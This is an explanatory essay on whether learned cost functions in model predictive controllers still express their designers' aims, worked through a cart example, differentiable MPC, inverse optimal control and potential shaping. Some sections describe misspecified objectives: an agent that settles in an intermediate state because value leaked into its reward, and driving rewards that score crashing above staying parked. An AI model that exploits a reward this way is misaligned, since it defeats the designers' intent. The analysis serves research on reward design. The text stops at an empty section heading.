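# Does a learned cost inside an explicit planner still mean what its designers intended?

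## How a planner's cost is learned

Many robots, vehicles and industrial plants choose their actions by explicit planning. A program predicts the outcomes of candidate action sequences, gives each predicted outcome a score called the cost, and carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. Engineers have traditionally written the whole program by hand, so the cost also expressed what they wanted the machine to do. Some newer systems keep the hand-written search but set the cost through training. The formula can still have the same weights on distance, speed and effort, but their values are now whatever made the training go well. How closely the cost still reflects the designers' aim depends on what the training measured and how the planner uses the learned cost.

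### The planner and its parts

A cart on a rail is a simple example. Its state is one number, x, its distance from a mark on the rail. At each step, a controller applies a push u, which changes the distance to x + u. The designers want the cart on the mark without much effort, so they set the cost of each step to x² + u².

The rule that predicts the next state, here x + u, is the planner's model. The quantity x² + u² is the stage cost. A planner can predict only a limited number of steps ahead (the horizon), so a terminal cost on the last predicted state accounts for what comes later. Constraints exclude some plans, such as those that need a stronger push than the motor can give. The search then finds the allowed plan with the lowest total cost.

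When the model is linear and the cost quadratic, as here, the planning problem is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) and can be solved exactly. Take a horizon of two steps, a terminal cost of x₂², and a cart that starts at x₀ = 10. The solution works backwards from the last step, where the best push minimises u₁² + (x₁ + u₁)². This gives u₁ = −x₁/2 and a remaining cost of x₁²/2. Adding the state cost x₁² makes the total from x₁ onwards 1.5x₁². The first push therefore minimises u₀² + 1.5(x₀ + u₀)², which gives u₀ = −0.6x₀. Starting from 10, the plan pushes by −6 to reach 4, then by −2 to reach 2, for a total cost of 160.

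Model predictive control (MPC) uses only the first push of that plan. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that solves the planning problem from the current state, applies the first action, and solves again from the resulting state. Here, the first push moves the cart to 4. A new two-step plan from 4 begins with a push of −2.4, instead of the old plan's −2, because the horizon has moved forward by a step. The cart's actual path is 10, 4, 1.6, 0.64, which no single plan contains.

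The planner's behaviour depends on its horizon. A one-step planner with terminal cost x₁² pushes back by 0.5 of the distance, a two-step planner by 0.6, a three-step planner by about 0.615, and an infinite-horizon planner by about 0.618. A one-step planner also pushes back by 0.618 if its terminal cost is 1.618x₁², because 1.618x² is the value function of this problem, the total future cost from x onward under the best control. Reiter and colleagues say that a terminal cost should ideally capture the cost still to come, and that a good approximation lets the planner use a shorter horizon. They note that in practice engineers often choose the terminal cost by rule of thumb or set it to zero.

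Real machines rarely have linear models, so planners usually approximate the problem around a trial plan, using a linear model and a quadratic cost. They solve the approximation, then repeat the process around the improved plan until it stops changing. Many nonlinear planners therefore rely on LQR to solve each approximation.

### Objective, signal and cost

The learned cost is the function that the planner minimises when it runs. It is easy to confuse with two other quantities involved in training. The first is the designers' objective, which is what they want the system to achieve and is often not written down. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that the performance people want may be hard to express as a formula. The second is the training signal, which is the loss or reward that the training procedure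 uses to adjust the weights.

The signal and the cost can differ even when both concern the same thing, such as path-following error. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *DiffTune-MPC*. First, the cost is summed over predicted steps, most of which never happen because MPC discards all but the first action of each plan, while the signal is summed over what the machine did. Second, the signal usually covers a much longer period than the planning horizon.

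The cart example shows how a learned weight can differ from the one the designers chose. Suppose the designers want to minimize total x² + u² over the cart's working life, and the training signal is exactly that total, measured over a long run. The cart has a one-step planner with terminal cost p·x₁², where p is learned. The best value of p is 1.618, even though the designers weighted distance and effort equally. The extra 0.618 accounts for the cost of all the steps beyond the planner's horizon.

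In that example, the signal at least has the same form as the objective. The relationship is less direct in *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tuned a planner for a full-size racing car, a Lexus LC 500, on an oval track. The designers wanted the car to drive fast while staying under control. Their training signal, computed in simulation, rewards speed at each step and penalizes leaving the track, sliding sideways beyond a set angle, and every step lost to an early spin-out. The planner's own cost contains none of those terms in that form. It penalizes squared deviations from a reference path and reference controls, abrupt control changes, and the time at which the car reaches the last planned point.

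### Three ways to train the cost

Imitation adjusts the cost until the planner acts like an expert, which can be a person but is often a slower, better-informed program. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) trains a racing planner with a six-step horizon to copy one with a 25-step horizon and perfect knowledge of the track. A neural network sets the short planner's cost weights at each moment, based on the onboard camera's view of the road. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between the first few steps of the two planners' plans. In simulation, the trained planner's laps were 0.6% slower than the expert's, compared with 7.5% for a six-step planner with fixed weights, and it needed over 90% less computing time per step than the expert. Because the training signal doesn't include lap time, the short planner's speed comes from copying a fast expert, and its weights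 take the values that make its six-step plans resemble the expert's 25-step plans.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert and instead scores the results of the system's own actions. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) applies one form of it, Q-learning, to a simulated district heating network. The method treats the planner's minimum cost, J(x), as a forecast of the total cost that will be incurred from state x onward. After each step, it compares the old forecast with the cost just incurred plus the new forecast, and adjusts the parameters in proportion to the difference.

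In the cart example, with p = 1 and no discounting to shrink later charges, the one-step planner's forecast from 10 is 150. The planner pushes the cart by −5, which incurs a charge of 100 + 25 = 125 and moves it to 5, where the forecast is 37.5. Together these total 162.5, so the old forecast was 12.5 too low. A small increase in p raises the forecast by 25 times as much, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the update adds 0.001 × 12.5 × 25 to p, raising it from 1 to about 1.31. Repeated updates settle at p = 1.618, where the gap is zero.

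As a precaution that affects how to interpret the result, Mallick and colleagues also leave the economic cost (electricity price times power) out of the learned part. Training instead adjusts a separate set of added terms, which start at zero. If performance stays poor, the scheme refits the model from data and resets those terms to zero.

Other reinforcement learning methods pass the gradient of the reward back through the planner. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) does this for racing drones, using a second network during training to estimate future reward.

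Inverse optimal control, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, infers a cost that would make recorded behaviour optimal. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) uses an expert's recorded behaviour and a model of the environment to infer the cost the expert is minimising. For LQR problems, the related-work survey in *SCaLE* (2026) describes significant progress in learning the state and action weight matrices from observed trajectories.

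Suppose an observer sees a controller always push the cart back by a fraction k of the distance, and assumes that the controller minimises q·x² + u² over an infinite horizon. Then q = k²/(1 − k), so a fraction of 0.618 gives q = 1, and 0.7 gives about 1.63. But if the observer assumes a two-step planner with the same weight q on every state, 0.7 gives about 1.70. The inferred cost thus depends on how the observer assumes the expert plans. The observer can also recover at most the ratio between the weights, since multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the plan unchanged. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) therefore fixes one weight before tuning the rest.

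Imitation succeeds if the actions match, but inverse optimal control succeeds only if the cost is right, though the same computation can serve both. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues used a simulated humanoid robot whose balancing controller was an MPC with 18 known cost weights. They started a second MPC from 20 random sets of weights and trained it to match the first one's actions in 100 demonstrations. After 1,000 training steps, the learned weights were a median distance of 0.59 from the true ones, measured across all 18 weights together; the starting values had ranged from 0.5 to 12. These conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the expert was minimising a cost of the learner's form with the learner's model. The experimenters could therefore check the learned weights against true ones, which recordings of people don't provide.

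People can also supply the training signal by choosing between pairs of trajectories. Krupa and colleagues train a classifier on such choices and use its output as the planner's objective.

### Passing a gradient through the search

Most of this training requires calculating how the planner's actions would change if a cost weight changed slightly. This is routine for an ordinary neural network, whose output is a formula in the weights, but a planner's output is the solution of a minimisation problem. One can record every iteration of the solver and differentiate through all of them, but this is slow and takes a lot of memory. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos et al., 2018) avoids this by differentiating the conditions that the finished solution satisfies.

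Return to the two-step planner, starting at 10, and let training adjust a weight q on the squared distance: the planner minimises q·x₁² + q·x₂² + u₀² + u₁². (The charge on the starting position is fixed and drops out.) At the cheapest plan, no small change to a push or a predicted state can lower the cost without breaking the model's equations. To write that down, attach a multiplier to each predicted state. The multiplier λ₁ is the rate at which the planned cost would rise if x₁ rose slightly, and λ₂ does the same job for x₂. The optimality conditions are:

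- 2q·x₁ + λ₂ = λ₁
- 2q·x₂ = λ₂
- 2u₀ + λ₁ = 0
- 2u₁ + λ₂ = 0
- x₁ = 10 + u₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁

With q = 1, the solution is the same plan as before, in which pushes of −6 and −2 move the state to 4 and then to 2. The multipliers are λ₁ = 12 and λ₂ = 4.

These equations must still hold after a small change in q, so the derivatives of their two sides with respect to q must be equal. Setting them equal is called implicit differentiation, and it gives a set of linear equations for how fast each quantity changes with q. Here the rates are −2 for the first push and 0 for the second, so raising q makes the planner push harder at the start and, to first order, leaves the second push unchanged.

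Suppose an expert at the same starting point pushes by −7. The training loss is the squared difference between the planner's first push and the expert's, (u₀ + 7)², which is currently 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to u₀ is 2, and the derivative of u₀ with respect to q is −2, so the derivative of the loss with respect to q is −4. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore raises q from 1 to 1.4. This changes the planner's first push to about −6.65 and reduces the loss to about 0.12. Further steps bring q to about 1.70, where the planner's first push matches the expert's.

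Amos and colleagues showed that solving one extra LQR problem is enough to find the gradient for every parameter, which avoids solving a fresh set of equations for each one. The extra problem keeps the model and quadratic cost of the original, but it starts from state zero and adds a linear cost whose coefficients are the slope of the loss. For the cart, call the pushes in the extra problem v₀ and v₁, and the states y₁ = v₀ and y₂ = y₁ + v₁. The problem is then to minimise y₁² + y₂² + v₀² + v₁² + 2v₀, where the 2 in the last term is the slope of the loss. The solution is v₀ = −0.4 and v₁ = 0.2, which gives y₁ = −0.4 and y₂ = −0.2. The gradient for q is 2(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) = 2(−1.6 − 0.4) = −4, as before. This backward pass adds almost no computation because the solver can reuse most of its work from the original plan.

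The same extra solution also yields gradients for the model. If the model is x + b·u, with b currently 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is +4. Training can therefore close the gap to the expert by raising the weight on distance or by weakening the predicted effect of a push, and at this point the two are equally effective. When both are trainable, the loss alone does not determine which one should change. Engineers do train both. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of home heating and cooling, describes planners whose dynamics and quadratic cost are trained together. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, the gradient reaches the cost weights, the planner's starting guess and the forecasts of surrounding traffic.

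A loss over a single plan cannot extend past the horizon. To train on a longer run, Tao and colleagues carry the derivatives forward through the MPC loop. A change in q alters the first push, which alters the next state, from which the planner plans again. Where a neural network produces the weights, as in the camera-guided racer, the chain rule also extends the gradient from the weights into the network.

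The method has limits that affect what training finds. It assumes that the solver has converged, and if the solver stops early, the gradient is usually wrong. Constraints can also make the gradient zero when the plan is still wrong. For example, if the cart's motor cannot push harder than 5, the planner's first push is −5 and stays there after a small change in q, so the gradient is zero even though the expert's push is −7. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues report that gradients jump when a constraint switches on or off, which can destabilise training, especially in long-horizon problems like racing. They tuned the Lexus with Bayesian optimisation instead, a trial-and-error search that needs no gradients. Although each LQR problem has a single best plan, training can still get stuck at many poor solutions, as half the runs did in one of Amos and colleagues' simplest tests.

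### Where these planners run, and what their builders claim

Published work from 2025 and 2026 covers drones, cars, buildings and process plants, much of it in simulation. *CA-AC-MPC* (Buo, Cammarota and colleagues, 2026) sped up the training of the drone-racing planner and tested it on a simulated course. Mallick and colleagues, who describe MPC as a state-of-the-art method in process control, simulated a heating network. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) simulated a chemical reactor and gave the planner a deliberately inaccurate model. Hardware tests include Trisovic and colleagues' small camera-guided car and the Lexus, which ran on a closed course.

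Interpretability is a common argument for these designs. Amos and colleagues point out that the cost and the model "can be extracted and analyzed on their own", unlike the contents of an ordinary learned controller. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) contrasts a planner with neural networks that "lack interpretability". For driving, *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) says cost-based planners provide "an interpretable interface between perception and action", and *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes methods that turn a driver's style into "interpretable MPC parameters". Trisovic and colleagues say these planners inherit the interpretability of classical control because they keep its structure.

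What the structure guarantees is that the weights have labels and that anyone can print them out. The Lexus shows what happens when engineers go on to read them. Some of the weights before and after tuning were:

| Weight on | Hand-tuned | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the last planned point | 10 | 129.3 |
| Deviation from the reference heading | 0.01 | 13.72 |
| Sideways slip | 1.0 | 11.70 |
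| Deviation from the reference turning rate | 10 | 0.080 |
| Deviation from the reference rear-axle torque | 0.0001 | 0.00000048 |

The tuned car averaged 2.44 metres per second faster than the hand-tuned one. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues explain this by the weights. In their account, a larger penalty on time and a smaller one on departures from the reference controls allow more aggressive driving, while the penalties on slip and heading help the car accelerate through turns. This explanation fits the car's behaviour. But the search changed these weights together, along with others and the tyre friction values in the model, so comparing the two settings cannot show how much any one weight contributed. The weights' labels also don't explain why the heading weight grew 1,372-fold even though the training signal contains no term for heading.

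## What it takes for a cost to state a goal

The engineers who tuned the Lexus could read every weight in its planner. Whether those weights still mean what the engineers intended depends on what "mean" requires. It could require any of four things:

- Ranking: the cost puts outcomes in the order that the designers would.
- Equivalence: the cost equals the intended one, apart from changes that never affect behaviour.
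- Replanning: the cost still produces the intended behaviour when the planner gets a different model, horizon or environment.
- Editing: when someone changes a term, behaviour changes as a reader of the cost would expect.

A cost can meet the ranking condition without being equivalent to the cost the designers intended. Suppose the designers want the lowest average total cost, but training produces a cost equal to the square of that total. When outcomes are known for sure, squaring never changes which of two has the lower cost, but it changes how the planner treats risk. If one plan costs 10 for sure and another costs 0 or 15 with equal chance, the designers would choose the gamble, which averages 7.5. A planner that averages the squares gets 100 for the safe plan and 112.5 for the gamble, so it chooses the safe plan.

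Two costs remain equivalent if one is multiplied by a positive number or changed by potential shaping, which adds to each step the change in some function of the state. Over a whole run, these additions sum to the difference between the function's values at the end and the start. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a marathon runner who adds a reward for beating the previous day's time. Without a matching penalty for slower days, the runner's best plan is to repeatedly slow down and then improve.

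On the cart, shaping could add 5x² for the next position and subtract 5x² for the current one. A planner with a very long horizon still pushes the cart back by 0.618 of its distance from the mark, because its plans end at the mark, where the added term is zero. A one-step plan ends before the mark, so the planner minimises u² + 6x₁² and pushes by 0.857 of the distance. The shaped cost meets the equivalence condition but fails the replanning condition. The designers' own cost, x² + u², also produces different pushes at different horizons, since a one-step planner using it pushes by only 0.5. The replanning condition therefore makes sense only for a stated range of models, horizons and environments.

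Editing can fail even when the other three conditions hold. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving reward (a cost with its sign reversed) that penalizes both collisions and repair bills, and so counts damage to the car twice. Suppose the total penalty for a collision should be 100, and the weights achieve this with 80 for the collision and 20 for the repairs. An engineer who deletes the repair term to allow more wear on the car also reduces the penalty for every collision by a fifth. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still lists redundancy among the recurring failures of reward design.

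Replanning is the closest of the four to how psychologists distinguish a goal from a habit. As Abel and Ho explain, a goal combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour. Experimenters test for this by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal. Giving a planner a corrected model is a similar test of its cost.

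### Terms that look like goals

A value function fails this test because it depends on the conditions it was computed for. For the cart, 1.618x² is the right terminal cost only while a push of 1 moves the cart by 1. Suppose the motor weakens and each push moves the cart half as far. If the engineers correct the model but keep the terminal cost, a one-step planner pushes by 0.58 times the distance, although the best push is now 0.78 times the distance. A long-horizon planner that minimises x² + u² finds the new best push once it has the right model.

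Mistaking value for reward can do far more damage than this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state that gives a reward of -1, collects a prize, then waits again. If the prize is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, going for the prize every time earns 19 per 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step.

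The intermediate state has a high value because the prize comes next. Suppose a little of that value gets into the reward, so that the state gives a reward of 1 instead of -1. Staying there now yields 1 per step, while going for the prize yields 21 per 102 steps. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is -1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward has this effect if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also show how the mixture can arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices, since people choose partly by what they expect to happen next.

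A search heuristic is any score that helps a limited search find good plans. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, considers a designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible. Wins and losses alone give the program little feedback, so a reward for taking the opponent's queen might help, but capturing queens is not the designer's goal.

Planners often apply a heuristic to the last state of each plan, as a terminal cost. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that this amounts to potential shaping, meaning that the two methods give totals that differ by a constant for plans with the same start. The cart's terminal cost of 1.618x₁², for example, is the designers' x₁² plus a heuristic of 0.618x₁². They also prove that changing the stage cost can do more, because a stage cost can favour one of two routes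 to the same final state, while a heuristic must adjust both plans equally. An engineer who trains only the terminal cost can therefore still read the stage cost as written.

The size of a penalty can be almost arbitrary. If the designers want the cart never to pass a barrier, they can add a penalty for passing it. A penalty of 1,000 gives the same plans as a penalty of a million, provided that staying behind the barrier always has the lower total cost, so neither number measures how bad a breach would be. Tuning weights exist to make the method work, for example by keeping a solver stable. Training cut the Lexus's weight on deviation from the reference torque about 200-fold, which is easier to understand as tuning than as a change in what the car is meant to do.

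### Preference and parameter

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Jonathan Sorg and others developed a theory of the difference between what designers want and what their machine maximises. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) starts from evolution. A fitness function scores an animal's whole history, while rewards for things like eating or exploring guide its behaviour from moment to moment. Exploring can be rewarding in itself because it helped the animal's ancestors reproduce.

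Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these two roles reward as preferences, which evaluates behaviour, and reward as parameters, which guides it. Designers normally use one function for both. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, call this a confound and argue that designers should often give a limited agent goals that differ from their own. Their experiments include short-sighted planners that perform better with such goals.

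The optimal reward problem is to find the best such reward. The designers try each candidate in the agent, let the agent act, and score the resulting history by their own objective. The best candidate depends on the agent and its environment as well as on what the designers want. For the one-step planner with the cart starting at 10, training raises p from 1 to 1.618 and cuts the total cost of a long run from 166.7 to 161.8, so the new weight is correct as a parameter.

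Bratman and colleagues report that if the candidate rewards include the designers' own, the best candidate does at least as well as the designers' reward by the designers' score. They also report that an agent with no limits gains nothing from a different reward. So if training moves a cost away from the designers' objective and performance improves, the new weights are probably making up for some limit in the planner. The improvement is good evidence about the parameter, but it doesn't show that the cost meets any of the four conditions.

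### Scores for controllers and scores for plans

In AI safety, inner alignment is the problem of making a trained system's objective match the one it was trained on. In a planner with a learned cost, these two objectives score different things. The training signal scores a whole controller, or policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The planner's cost scores a single trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

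In the cart example, the signal is a function of p that gives the total cost of a long run, such as 161.8 for p = 1.618. The one-step planner's cost is a function of the push. With the same p and the cart at 10, it is 65.5 for a push of −5 and 61.8 for a push of −6.18, leaving out the fixed charge on the starting position. Because the two functions take different inputs, comparing these values with the signal's cannot show whether the functions agree.

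Knox and colleagues give the usual definition of a policy's score, J, as the average of the trajectory score, G, over the trajectories that the policy produces. Where a training signal has this form, engineers can compare its G with the planner's cost on the same trajectories. They can also average the planner's cost over each policy's trajectories and check whether this ranks the policies in the same order as the signal does. Abel and Ho treat the ranking of policies as the meaning of a reward, so a reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way.

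Even then, the comparison can be hard to interpret, because plans usually cover far fewer steps than G does. And if the signal rewards imitation, as it does for the camera-guided racer, a perfect copy of a bad driver would get a perfect score. Someone who says a learned cost agrees with its training signal therefore needs to specify the trajectories or policies on which they agree, and whether the signal itself reflects what the designers want.

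### Goals that a sum of costs can express

Some aims may have no cost that expresses them. The reward hypothesis, put forward by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved when this is true. They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to finite histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the preference has five properties:

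- Completeness: it compares any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: it never runs in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then A mixed with some chance of C is better than B mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

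Some ordinary engineering aims lack these properties. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible while keeping its average energy use within 2 units a day. Plan A gives 10 trips for 1 unit, and plan B gives 15 trips for 3 units. A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked. A averages 5 trips for 0.5 units, and B averages 7.5 trips for 1.5 units. B is now within the limit, so it becomes the better plan. Independence rules out this reversal, so no reward of this kind can represent the firm's aim. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

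Wanting total reward to be predictable as well as high can violate temporal γ-indifference, because the best next step may depend on the reward earned so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, handle many goals of this sort by adding a running total of past rewards to the state. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify objectives and concluded that none can both express the widest range of objectives and be easily optimised.

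Hard constraints let a planner respect some limits that a sum of costs cannot express, so the cost alone may not show the whole goal. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable cost exists for a goal with all five properties, and training may have found a different cost.

### Hand-written rewards for driving

Hand-written costs can also miss the designers' intention. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In 13 of the papers, the reward included terms for how the car drove, such as staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, as well as for results. Of the ten papers the auditors studied closely, eight had such terms, and none of the eight separated them from the true objective or discussed whether they changed the best policy.

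For nine papers, the auditors could compute the reward for leaving the car parked and for driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. In seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash scored higher. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked, so these seven rewards fail the ranking condition.

The auditors then calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking would score equally under each of nine published rewards. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns −50, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking then score equally when a third of trips succeed, or one crash every 10 kilometres. Under all nine rewards, even the strictest, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

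The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, to which real safety standards don't apply. A practical argument for small crash penalties is that a large one can teach an unskilled system never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or raise the collision weight to its true value during training. Either way, the final reward would still encode an acceptable level of risk.

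The research groups behind eight of the papers told the auditors that they had designed their rewards by training a system, watching it drive, adjusting the reward, and repeating this until they were satisfied. Their hand-written weights were therefore also parameters, tuned by eye. Comparing a learned cost with a hand-written one often means comparing two tuned costs, and the hand-written one may never have met the ranking condition.

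## Different costs that produce the same behaviour

An engineer usually cannot work out a controller's cost from its behaviour, even if they can watch it for as long as they like, know its model and horizon, and know that every action it takes is exactly optimal for some cost. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a quadratic cost from optimal behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the problem from Kalman's work through economics to machine learning. They explain that imitation needs only a cost that reproduces the observed actions, but predicting what the controller will do in a different environment requires the cost it actually minimises.

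### Scale

Exactly optimal behaviour reveals at most the ratios between weights, which is why engineers fix one weight before tuning the rest. It also leaves open any constant added to the charge for every step, as long as all plans have the same length. (If a plan can finish early, the constant acts as a charge for time.)

Even with one weight fixed, different costs can still produce the same behaviour. Suppose a single planner controls two carts on separate rails, and its cost counts distance and effort five times as heavily for the first cart as for the second. Neither cart affects the other, so both move exactly as they would with equal weights. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) gives general conditions, for large populations of interacting agents, under which different cost matrices can lead to the same control even when the matrices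 differ by more than a common scale.

The factor of five starts to matter when the carts share a resource. Suppose each cart is 10 from its mark, and a shared battery limits the two pushes to a total of 6. A one-step planner with equal weights gives each cart a push of 3, while one with the unequal weights gives the first cart 4.33 and the second 1.67. Data from before the carts shared a battery would show no sign of this priority.

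### Potential shaping and the model

Potential shaping can change a cost far more than scaling does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can pick any function Φ of the state, add γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward at every step, and leave the best policies unchanged in every environment, where γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward once for each step of delay. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that this changes the total over n steps by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). Plans can end in different states, so in a planner with a finite horizon the terminal cost has to cancel the γⁿΦ(last state) term. The one-step push changed in the last section because the cart's cost was shaped by 5x² without cancelling that term.

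This time we shape the cost by 3x² and cancel the end term. The model gives the next state as x + u, the stage cost is x² + u², the terminal cost is x², and there is no discounting. Shaping adds 3(x + u)² − 3x² = 6xu + 3u² to each step, so the stage cost becomes x² + 6xu + 4u². Cancelling the end term changes the terminal cost to x² − 3x² = −2x².

The planner behaves exactly as before, although anyone who read the new terminal cost as a goal would conclude that the designers wanted the cart to end up far from the mark. From 10, a one-step plan that pushes by −5 costs 150 under the original cost and −150 under the shaped one. A push of −4 costs 152 and −148. The shaped cost is 300 lower for every push, so −5 is the best choice under both costs. The same argument works for any horizon.

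Now suppose the motor weakens, so that a push of 1 moves the cart by only 0.5, and the engineers correct the model to x + 0.5u. The original cost gives a push of −0.4x. The shaped cost gives −(4/7)x, or about −0.57x. From 10, the original planner's push and the resulting distance cost 80 by the designers' measure, and the shaped planner's cost 83.7. The two costs were equivalent for the old model only. Other amounts of shaping give other results:

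| Shaping | Stage cost | Terminal cost | Push under x + u | Push under x + 0.5u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x² + u² | x² | −0.5x | −0.4x |
| −x² | x² − 2xu | 2x² | −0.5x | 0 |
| x² | x² + 2xu + 2u² | 0 | −0.5x | −0.5x |
| 3x² | x² + 6xu + 4u² | −2x² | −0.5x | −0.57x |

An imitation loss computed with the old motor is identical for all four rows, so training does not favour any of them. After the correction, the planner in the second row stops pushing. The correction has no effect on the planner in the third row, because a one-step plan uses the model only to compute the terminal cost, and this planner has no terminal cost. Its stage cost already contains the old model's prediction of where each push would lead.

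These failures don't contradict the 1999 theorem, which covers every environment, because the theorem applies Φ to the state that actually follows. The program's formula, 6xu + 3u², replaced the next state with x + u, which fixed the old motor's strength inside the cost. If the program had instead stored the shaping as 3(next x)² − 3x² and let the planner fill in the next x from its current model, correcting the model would also have corrected the cost. Every plan's total would again have differed from the original by the starting value of 3x², and the planner would have pushed by −0.4x. A quadratic cost in the current state and action can include a term like 6xu, but it can't take the next state as a separate input.

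### The full set of equivalent costs

Exactly optimal behaviour leaves even more open than scaling and shaping. Skalse and colleagues describe the whole set of rewards that share the same best actions. In terms of costs, take any function Ψ of the state to serve as the future cost. A new cost c has the same best actions as the old one if, in every state,

c(state, action) + γ · (average of Ψ over next states) ≥ Ψ(state),

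with equality for the best actions and for no others. The condition fixes the charge for the right action once someone has chosen Ψ. A wrong action only has to cost more, by any amount. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, give a simple case: charging a² and charging a⁴ for an action a both make doing nothing the best choice. Watching a controller that never makes mistakes cannot show how bad the designers think each mistake would be.

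An observer who sees only one action in each state may not know whether the other actions were worse. Wang and colleagues point out that some costs make every trajectory optimal. For example, suppose the cart has a stage cost of x² − (x + u)² and a terminal cost of x². Every plan that starts at x = 10 then has a total cost of 100, so any recorded behaviour is optimal. Inverse methods need some rule to exclude such answers. Wang and colleagues require the cost to make at least some actions worse than others. In an early machine-learning paper on the problem, published in 2000, Ng and Russell chose the reward that separated the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. These rules help an algorithm return a usable cost, but they add no evidence about which cost the expert had.

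Other kinds of data leave less freedom. Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined for many of them, assuming an unlimited supply:

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Best actions in every state | The function Ψ, and how much worse each wrong action is |
| Action frequencies of a controller that errs in a known, regular way | Shaping, and changes that average to zero over the possible next states |
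| Preferences between lotteries over complete runs | Scale, shaping that is equal at all starting states, and charges for transitions that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | The same, except for scale |
| Noisy comparisons of partial runs of any length | Only charges for impossible transitions |

Noise in people's choices helps because the rate of mistakes indicates how close two runs are in value. If a person picks the worse run 40% of the time, the two are probably close, whereas the choices of someone who never errs reveal only which run is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this works only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly. The result in the last row also depends on people comparing, for example, a single step with an empty run.

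Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that the data leave with the ambiguity that the user can tolerate. If the user only wants the best policy in the same environment, the ambiguity in most of these sources is harmless, because every cost consistent with the data gives a policy that is also best under the true cost. This covers much of what engineers want from imitation, but not planning with a corrected model.

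When a cost can depend on the next state, training data do not determine its value for transitions that never occur in training. With the old motor, a push of −5 from 10 always takes the cart to 5, so data from that motor cannot show what the cost should be if the same push takes the cart to 7.5, as it does when the motor is half as strong. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any set of values assigned to states and actions, some cost fits the training environment as well as the true cost does and produces exactly those values wherever the new environment behaves differently. The two ways of writing the cart's shaping are an example, since they agree on every transition the old motor can produce and disagree on the rest. A learned cost that can depend on the next state could take the form that survives a correction, but data from one motor do not favour that form.

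### What a receding-horizon planner reveals

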